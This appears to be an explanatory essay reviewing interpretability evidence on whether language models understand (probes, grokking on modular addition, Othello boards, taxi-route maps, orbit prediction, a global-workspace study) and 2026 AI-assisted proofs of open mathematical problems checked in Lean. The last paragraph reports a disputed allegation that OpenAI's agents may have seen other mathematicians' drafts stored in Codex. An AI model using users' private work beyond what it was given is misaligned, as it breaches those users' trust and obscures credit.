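A transformer passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for the token, called activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews research on these inner workings from a philosophical point of view. It describes the common working hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. On this hypothesis, the further a token's activations lie in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the more strongly the model represents the bridge.

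Researchers look for such directions with a probe, a small separate program that learns to tell from the activations alone whether something is true of the input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. A positive score means yes. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the probe learned w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Activations of (3, 1) would score 4, which is a yes, and activations of (1, 3) would score −2, which is a no.

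A probe that does well on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a classifier might detect jet streams in a climate simulation that has no variable for them. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations along the direction they found and observe the effect on the output. A specific change that they could predict is convincing evidence, whereas merely breaking the model would prove little.

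In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activations that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the bridge.

### A network that learned to add on a circle

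The clearest case of a general rule inside a model comes from a very small, one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112, much as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The training data included some of the 12,769 possible sums with their answers, but not the rule.

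The model soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as a system that had memorised the answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%, a sudden change that researchers call "grokking".

As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the network had learned to treat each number as a turn around a circle. A full turn is 113 steps, so each step is about 3.19 degrees. The number 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, or one full turn and another 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because going round the circle does it automatically. To combine two turns A and B, it uses a rule from trigonometry,

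cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

and the matching rule for sines. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined turn. The right answer scores 1.

On a single circle, however, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as much. The network therefore does the same calculation on circles that turn at five different speeds and adds up the scores. A simplified version with two circles shows why this helps. On the fast circle here, each step is 20 times as large:

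| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The slow circle hardly separates 13 from 14, and the fast one hardly separates 13 from 30, but only 13 does well on both.

To find out when the network switched methods, the team disabled parts of it at different points in training, a technique called ablation. They tested the network without the circle method and with only that method. The circle method formed gradually, while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only after further training had removed the memorised answers.

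This is good evidence that training a network to predict answers can produce a general rule. But the network learned only one task, and it switched from memorising answers to using a rule only when training penalised the large weights needed to memorise thousands of answers. A language model has much more room to keep memorised answers alongside any rule it learns.

### A board that the network never saw

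Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip several discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on such lists to predict legal moves, without giving it a board or the rules. They also withheld every game that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the transformer still predicted legal moves in those games.

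The team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes did poorly. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complicated probe may compute part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the activations. Nanda and colleagues solved this problem by training probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly.

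Both teams also altered the network's representation of the board, for example by flipping a disc from black to white. The network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which shows that it was using this representation to choose its moves.

The network didn't always rely on the board. Towards the end of a game, when few squares were left, it seemed to switch to simpler tricks. Later work also found many narrow rules in the network, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

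### Good directions from an incoherent map

A program can nearly always make legal moves without any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

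"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes a stricter test of whether a network has a world model, an internal representation of how a domain is structured and changes. Transformers learned to predict the next direction in lists such as "east" and "north", which were made from records of taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes between places and another from random walks.

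The compression test takes two different routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still to reach, so any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. The score is the share of cases in which the network accepts the same continuations after both routes, where accepting means giving each turn a probability above 1%. A distinction test measures how many of the continuations that are legal from one place but not from another the network correctly identifies.

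| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid route, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid route, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time for journeys it hadn't seen. But it often treated the same place as two different places, depending on how it had got there. It also failed when the researchers forced it off its route. If a typical route has about 40 turns, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means about a third of journeys include at least one. A fall in the success rate from 99% to 69% would then mean that nearly every detour led to failure.

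Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions implied. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's real street map.

The tests are somewhat harsh on the shortest-route network. Its training routes contained no pointless turns, so little in its training would lead it to give such a turn a probability above 1%, even if the turn was legal. This problem doesn't apply to the random-walk network, which still scored only 0.50 on compression. Its better results don't show that random routes are better training material, because it was also much larger and trained on about 30 times as many routes.

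In the street-map experiments, a probe could read the current intersection from the networks' activations in more than 90% of cases. By that measure the networks tracked their location, but the probe did not test whether they had a coherent map.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two of Li's Othello networks. The network trained on computer-generated games did well, but the one trained on championship games did poorly. Its play broke down when the researchers replaced its moves with other legal ones. Earlier tests had found little difference between the two networks.

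They also gave eight language models puzzles about who sits where among three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, where the best model scored 0.53. When two sets of clues meant the same thing, GPT-4 often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without the long reasoning of later systems.

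### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets precisely enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the sun and each planet, and he could use the same force to solve other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also have learned the force that Newton discovered.

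They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A system that already represents masses and distances should need only a few examples, since the force follows from them by a short formula:

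F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

The forces the network predicted were badly wrong. The researchers took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each sample. The program found a different formula each time, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

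Part of the task may have been impossible. Heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, especially in a simulation that ignores the planets' pull on one another. A network given only positions can hardly infer the mass. But the positions do give the distance, and three of the five formulas omit it.

The follow-up *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure was still unclear. The data seem to have been good enough in principle. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it.

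They also ran a similar test with Othello. They randomly labeled each board position 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to play Othello scored 0.70, and one with no training in the game scored 0.71. Learning Othello had not made the transformer rely more on the board position when it learned a new task.

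The researchers suggest that such networks learn just enough about the board to work out the legal moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves. Deep understanding requires more than a representation that is good enough for one task but poor for another.

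### General and narrow mechanisms side by side

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published methods for tracing which parts of a production model contribute to a particular answer. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the researchers traced tasks as varied as medical diagnosis and planning a poem. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 ran several calculations at once. One gave an estimate of around 92 for the total, another gave its last two digits as 95, and another gave its last digit as 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

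Something similar happened when the model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where two pathways combined to produce the answer. The words "plays" and "sport" made every sport more likely, while the name made basketball more likely and other sports less so.

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and they divide it into three tiers:

| Tier | What the model connects | Findings that reach it |
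|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge direction |
| State of the world | Facts about things, including facts that change | Recall of where the bridge is; the Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts, by means of one rule | Modular addition |

The division is useful because a model can reach different tiers in different subjects. The street-map networks had something like a concept of each intersection, since a probe could find it, but they represented the connections between intersections poorly. The orbit network predicted individual facts very accurately without learning the principle behind them.

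The evidence for principled understanding is the weakest, because its best example is a one-layer network that only does addition. Beckmann and Queloz describe that network's understanding as "crystallized", meaning that training fixed its rule and it can't work out a new one for a new kind of problem. They doubted that language models were good at working out new rules, and cited ARC-AGI as the main test of this ability. Models now do very well on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, but the scores don't show how they solve the problems.

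Their main reservation is that a language model is a "motley mix of mechanisms". General rules, rough estimates and memorised answers all run at once, and apparently nothing selects which should prevail. They compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

Even when a model has a mechanism that reasons correctly, other mechanisms can override it. In one study, researchers found a circuit (a group of components that together perform one task) that correctly handled the logic of arguments like "all A are B, all B are C". But models were less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one that apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences were. This may also help explain why some models fail when a problem changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

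Another study suggests that general and narrow mechanisms are partly separable. The researchers identified weights that matter for many different inputs and weights that matter for only a few. Removing the weights that matter for only a few inputs made a model much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but left most of its logical reasoning intact.

### Multi-step reasoning and a shared workspace

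According to global workspace theory, an influential neuroscientific account of consciousness, many specialised processes work in parallel in the brain, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that something with functions similar to this workspace has developed in the company's Claude models.

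For each token in the model's vocabulary, the team calculated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to find which tokens the model is generally disposed to produce, regardless of what it is producing at the moment. At any point, only about 25 of these directions are active beyond chance, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

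One prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", requires identifying the animal as a spider. The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step had its effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model identified the animal before computing the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the direction for "spider" already contained the answer 8 and that the swap simply replaced one answer with another.

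The team also tested whether one representation serves many purposes. They replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. A concept that a model can use in several ways is close to what the accounts of understanding require, but even at double strength the swap worked only about half the time.

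Some tasks bypass the workspace. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace, it named French and Victor Hugo instead. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had the same information in more than one place and used it differently for different tasks.

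In the experiment most relevant to the claim about 2025, the researchers suppressed the workspace by removing the ten most active directions at each token, across many layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while scores on MMLU's multiple-choice exams hardly changed. A model can apparently pass such exams without the mechanism it needs to combine two facts internally, so a high MMLU score is weak evidence that it can combine them.

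Suppressing the workspace also hurt the model's performance on school mathematics less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps seem to serve some of the same function as the workspace, so the weakness may matter less for reasoning models.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. They don't claim to have found everything that the theory attributes to the brain, such as separate processors that compete to enter the workspace, or signals that loop back to them. They describe their method as approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic is less careful in its summary for general readers, writing that without the workspace Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", although the effect varied a great deal from task to task in the study.

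Anthropic studied its own models, so outside checks matter. It invited comments from experts including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache write that the study changed partly in response to their questions during several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Their criticism is useful, but it isn't an independent replication. Other researchers can apply the method to open-weight models, but only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude.

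### From small networks to frontier models and people

Most of the detailed results come from small networks trained on one task, and it is unclear how far they apply to frontier models. Some of the favourable findings seem to hold in larger models. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies in which full-sized language models also used several frequencies for ordinary addition, and one in which larger models trained on Othello formed similar internal representations of the board. But Keller and Eisenmann warn that these methods are still far from explaining everything language models do. The newest model in the workspace study is Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody appears to have published comparable work on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

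The unfavourable findings are just as hard to extend to frontier models. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, whereas a frontier model has been trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law and doesn't need to rediscover it. The network's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can solve a physics problem with a known law, but it gives more reason to doubt that a model could find a law nobody has written down.

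It would also be unfair to expect models to have a completely coherent picture of a subject, because experts don't have one either. Kepler predicted orbits without Newton's law, and few people would say he understood nothing about the planets. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but argue that people can notice a bad shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases.

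None of these studies gave people the same test. A taxi driver with 20 years' experience in Manhattan might well draw a map with missing streets and wrong angles, and score poorly on a strict test of it. She would still be able to find a way around a closed road, which the network trained on shortest routes usually failed to do. A fair comparison would give drivers and networks the same detours and count how many of each reached the destination.

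## Open research problems as a test case

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so new results challenge the claim that language models lack deep understanding. The most plausible alternative explanation is search. A system that makes a huge number of attempts and can reliably recognise a correct one might succeed with only a modest grasp of the subject.

Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of being right. Ten thousand independent attempts will produce about ten correct proofs, and the chance of getting at least one is over 99.99%. Picking the correct proofs out from the roughly 9,990 bad ones requires a reliable check. But if each attempt has only one chance in a billion, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Blind guessing would do far worse still, because a long proof has so many possible steps. Search can therefore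 work only for a system that already proposes sensible steps, and people disagree about how much understanding that takes.

### Known answers and open problems

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Its problems are at research level, but the people who wrote them know the answers. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version, which dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that version's 43 Tier 4 problems in September. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

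The comparison isn't exact because the two scores come from different sets, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would have meant only about 9% on the remaining problems.

Models do much worse on problems whose answers nobody knows. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Epoch AI has a set of 68 that were still open. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (about 3%) under a fixed budget and reportedly five (about 7%) across all attempts.

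These percentages are useful because they account for failures. Developers' announcements usually leave failures out, so readers can't tell whether a company solved five problems out of 68 or five out of 5,000. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, complained in a post on 8 September 2026 that AI companies refuse to disclose their negative results or how they reached their solutions, which makes it harder to tell which problems are still beyond AI.

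Ngo's prediction that people would stay ahead at scientific breakthroughs held up to its deadline at the end of 2025. These are some of the main results that followed in 2026:

| Announced | Result | Status at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture (OpenAI) | Mathematicians have checked and simplified the proof |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem, with an outside force (OpenAI) | Computer check passed; the written paper differs from the checked proof |
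| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on many problems (OpenAI) | Many have computer-checkable proofs; the others may contain errors |
| 26 October | Existence part of the Yang–Mills problem (OpenAI) | OpenAI's committee of outside physicists is satisfied |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude) | Several independent computer checks passed |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes problem, with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | Nobody outside the team can fully check it yet |

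Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann are three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

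### What the computer checks establish

Most of these results depend on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small part of Lean's software, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Mathematicians can therefore trust a proof that passes these checks, even if the AI model that wrote it is unreliable.

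The check covers only the exact statement in the code, so a person still has to compare that statement with the original question. For example, whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two *prime* numbers is a famous open problem. If the statement in the code had "whole" in place of "prime", a proof would pass the check easily but leave the problem unsolved.

Experts have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its shared library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized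 Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a second, independently written kernel also accepted it. Rubinstein used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run his check, but the kernels verified the proof, and he published the scripts so anyone can repeat the check.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the computing cost at roughly $6–10 million.

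The Lean proof passes Lean's check, and mathematicians generally accept it. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the 166-page paper OpenAI published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

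OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force, something like stirring, to push the fluid. The official problem allows this, and the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. In their November paper, Alpöge and Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claim a breakdown without any outside force. They have not yet released a file of numerical data that others need to check a key step.

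Five physicists compared OpenAI's Lean statement of the Yang–Mills result with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that OpenAI had not shared the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand".

The 722 manuscripts, which came from the same unreleased model as the Navier–Stokes proof, are harder to assess as a group. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release. Either number shows how much the model can produce, but mathematicians have to judge the manuscripts without Lean proofs one by one.

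### How a model helped to solve an Erdős problem

A smaller result shows more clearly what a model can contribute. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, so {4, 6} is primitive, but {3, 6} isn't because 3 divides 6. In 1935 Erdős studied the sum of 1/(a log a) over the numbers a in such a set. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is large, the sum is at most slightly more than 1. Their conjecture is number 1196 in the standard list of Erdős's problems.

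Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, proved it with a method that output from the model GPT-5.4 Pro had suggested. It uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. In outline, the process starts at a large number n and divides it by one of its prime powers, such as 2, 3, 4 or 9. It then does the same to the result, and so on. The chance of dividing n by a power of the prime p is

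log p / log n.

From 12, the process can divide by 2, 3 or 4. The chance of dividing by 3 is log 3 / log 12, or about 0.44. The chance is log 2 / log 12, or about 0.28, for each of 2 and 4. The three chances add up to 1 because 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so the logarithms of its prime factors add up to log 12. The chances add up to 1 in the same way for every whole number greater than 1.

Each number the process reaches divides all the earlier ones, so it can never visit two members of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. Starting from 12, for example, the process visits 6 with a chance of about 0.28 and 4 with a chance of about 0.44, but never both. With suitable starting numbers, the chance of visiting a large number a is very close to 1/(a log a). Adding these chances over a primitive set of large numbers gives almost exactly the sum in the conjecture,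 so that sum can't be much more than 1.

Neither ingredient is new. The quantity log p is the value of the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes, and Markov chains are standard in probability. The new step was to use them together on this problem, an approach mathematicians seem to have overlooked since 1935. A great deal of good human mathematics also consists of applying known methods in a new place.

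The eight mathematicians, who include Tao, used the idea to prove another conjecture from 1966, to give a shorter proof of a known theorem about primitive sets, and to prove a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists saw as unifying the area. A lucky trick would probably not have had so many uses, so the suggestion seems to have captured something real about how the results in this area depend on one another. But people who knew the area well found these wider uses, so the results are weaker evidence that the model had identified them.

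An OpenAI model made a larger contribution to the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n. The model found sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number, so the number grows faster than he conjectured. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". People then improved the exposition with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and mathematicians simplified and generalised the proof.

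If the model needed only one attempt, the calculation about 10,000 guesses doesn't explain its success. It may still have tried many approaches within that attempt, and OpenAI may have failed on other problems. A second system appears to have found much the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked without internet access for 15 rounds, carrying forward partial results, objections and failed attempts. The research team judged that the agents' 22-page draft reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The team ran the agents after OpenAI's announcement, when it already knew that the conjecture was false and that an AI model could show it.

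### Cleverness and intelligence

In December 2025, before any of these results, Tao distinguished intelligence from what he called "artificial general cleverness". He doubted that current tools could reach genuine general intelligence. He defined general cleverness as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might be random, reliant on brute force, fallible, or derived from similar tricks in the training data. Such a system can still be very useful, especially if strict checking filters out its mistakes. He compared the result to a magic trick that is less impressive once one knows how it works.

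Tao wrote that cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in people but much more separate in AI tools. This is close to the distinction between competence and comprehension, except that cleverness describes how a system succeeds as well as how often.

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof fits his description fairly well. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, told Mint that he saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work on a programme that a person had already laid out. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such earlier work to build on, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

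The primitive sets proof fits Tao's description less well, because a method that settles several questions at once isn't ad hoc. His own paper is some of the better evidence against applying that description to everything models do, though he hasn't necessarily changed his mind.

Tao's posts from September 2026 concern what mathematicians learn from AI proofs. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, he warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that a solution would do little for weather forecasting, which already has good methods. Two days later he suggested that AI companies should compete to be first with a new mathematical insight instead of a solution.

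Many mathematicians had the same complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, and that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding is the purpose of academic mathematics and that usefulness depends on it, because without it people can't work out what they need to know.

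A reader's failure to learn from a proof doesn't show that its author failed to understand it. A brilliant mathematician can write an unreadable paper, particularly in a hurry, and OpenAI was in a hurry, having started work after hearing rumours on 1 September that others had solved two Millennium problems. People can also publish proofs they don't fully understand. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called releasing the proof in that state "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of all possible books and takes it off the shelf without claiming to have written it.

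### What a new proof shows and what it leaves open

A correct proof of an open problem is strong evidence that a system can find consequences of known theorems. Reciting textbook arguments won't lead to a result that specialists had missed for 90 years. Using a proof checker such as Lean doesn't remove this evidence, since Lean only accepts or rejects steps and something else has to propose them.

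The evidence about correcting mistakes is less clear. Lean immediately flags a wrong step, so the record of a system that uses it doesn't show how often the system would have noticed the error by itself. The system still has to repair the error, though, and repairing a long argument can require knowing which later steps depend on the broken one.

Another mark of understanding is being able to explain why a result holds. The primitive sets proof has a short explanation, which is that a process that always moves to a divisor can't visit two numbers when neither divides the other. Nobody has yet given an equally clear account of why OpenAI's fluid breaks down. OpenAI's formal proof in Lean was also right, but its paper didn't match it. This resembles the models that could define a concept but then misused it, except that their written account was the correct part. The comparison fails if the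 system found two different proofs, one for the paper and one in Lean.

Work on the Riemann proof suggests that an explanation can come after the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge wrote that his code was "full of garbage". He also said that his talk of a 250,000-page written version had been a joke. On 25 November, five days after his announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. On Wilkenfeld's view of understanding as compression, the shorter proof is progress, although short code can be as hard to follow as long code. Rubinstein has used three AI models to help him write a 265-page guide to the argument. The guide was still incomplete as an explanation on 22 November, because it reduced the hypothesis to 13 claims that it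 didn't prove.

An examiner could test a model's grasp of its own proof more directly by changing an assumption and asking which step fails. After the September result, for example, an examiner could have asked the system what goes wrong when the outside force is removed, and whether any part of the construction still works. Lean could check some of the answers. This would test comprehension better than another proof of the same kind, because a model can find a proof through long search without having an overview of it.

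### Choosing problems and judging results

A proof also does not show whether the system could have chosen a problem worth solving. OpenAI aimed its agents at the Millennium problems because they were famous and because of the rumours. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Tao wrote on 8 September that identifying a promising problem is now the scarce resource, since even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first.

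There is some evidence of this kind of judgement in models. In August 2026 Claude found a related result while trying, unsuccessfully, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. By Anthropic's account, the model offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising a useful by-product is part of research, and a system that pursued only its assigned target would have discarded this one. But the example comes from the model's developer, and the result extended ideas that mathematicians already had.

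The results are worse where no program can check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

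This fits the idea that models are better at carrying out research than at judging it. An agent can quickly check whether its code runs, but it has no similar check for whether the experiment answers an interesting question. But two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Reviewers also reject most papers submitted to NeurIPS, so the relevant baseline is how often the same authors would reject work by a capable researcher who had only the question and the same amount of time.

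Credit can be hard to assign even when the result is good. Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) describes an objection from a Copenhagen research group, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had already decided that the system was worth years of work, and they may also have supplied part of the answer. How much Claude added depends on what the group told it.

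Buckmaster raised a similar suspicion about Navier–Stokes. He and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex, and he told NPR that circumstantial evidence suggested OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, and says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. Outsiders can't check this without the agents' records. A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, but it could still have received a hint from someone who had nearly solved it.
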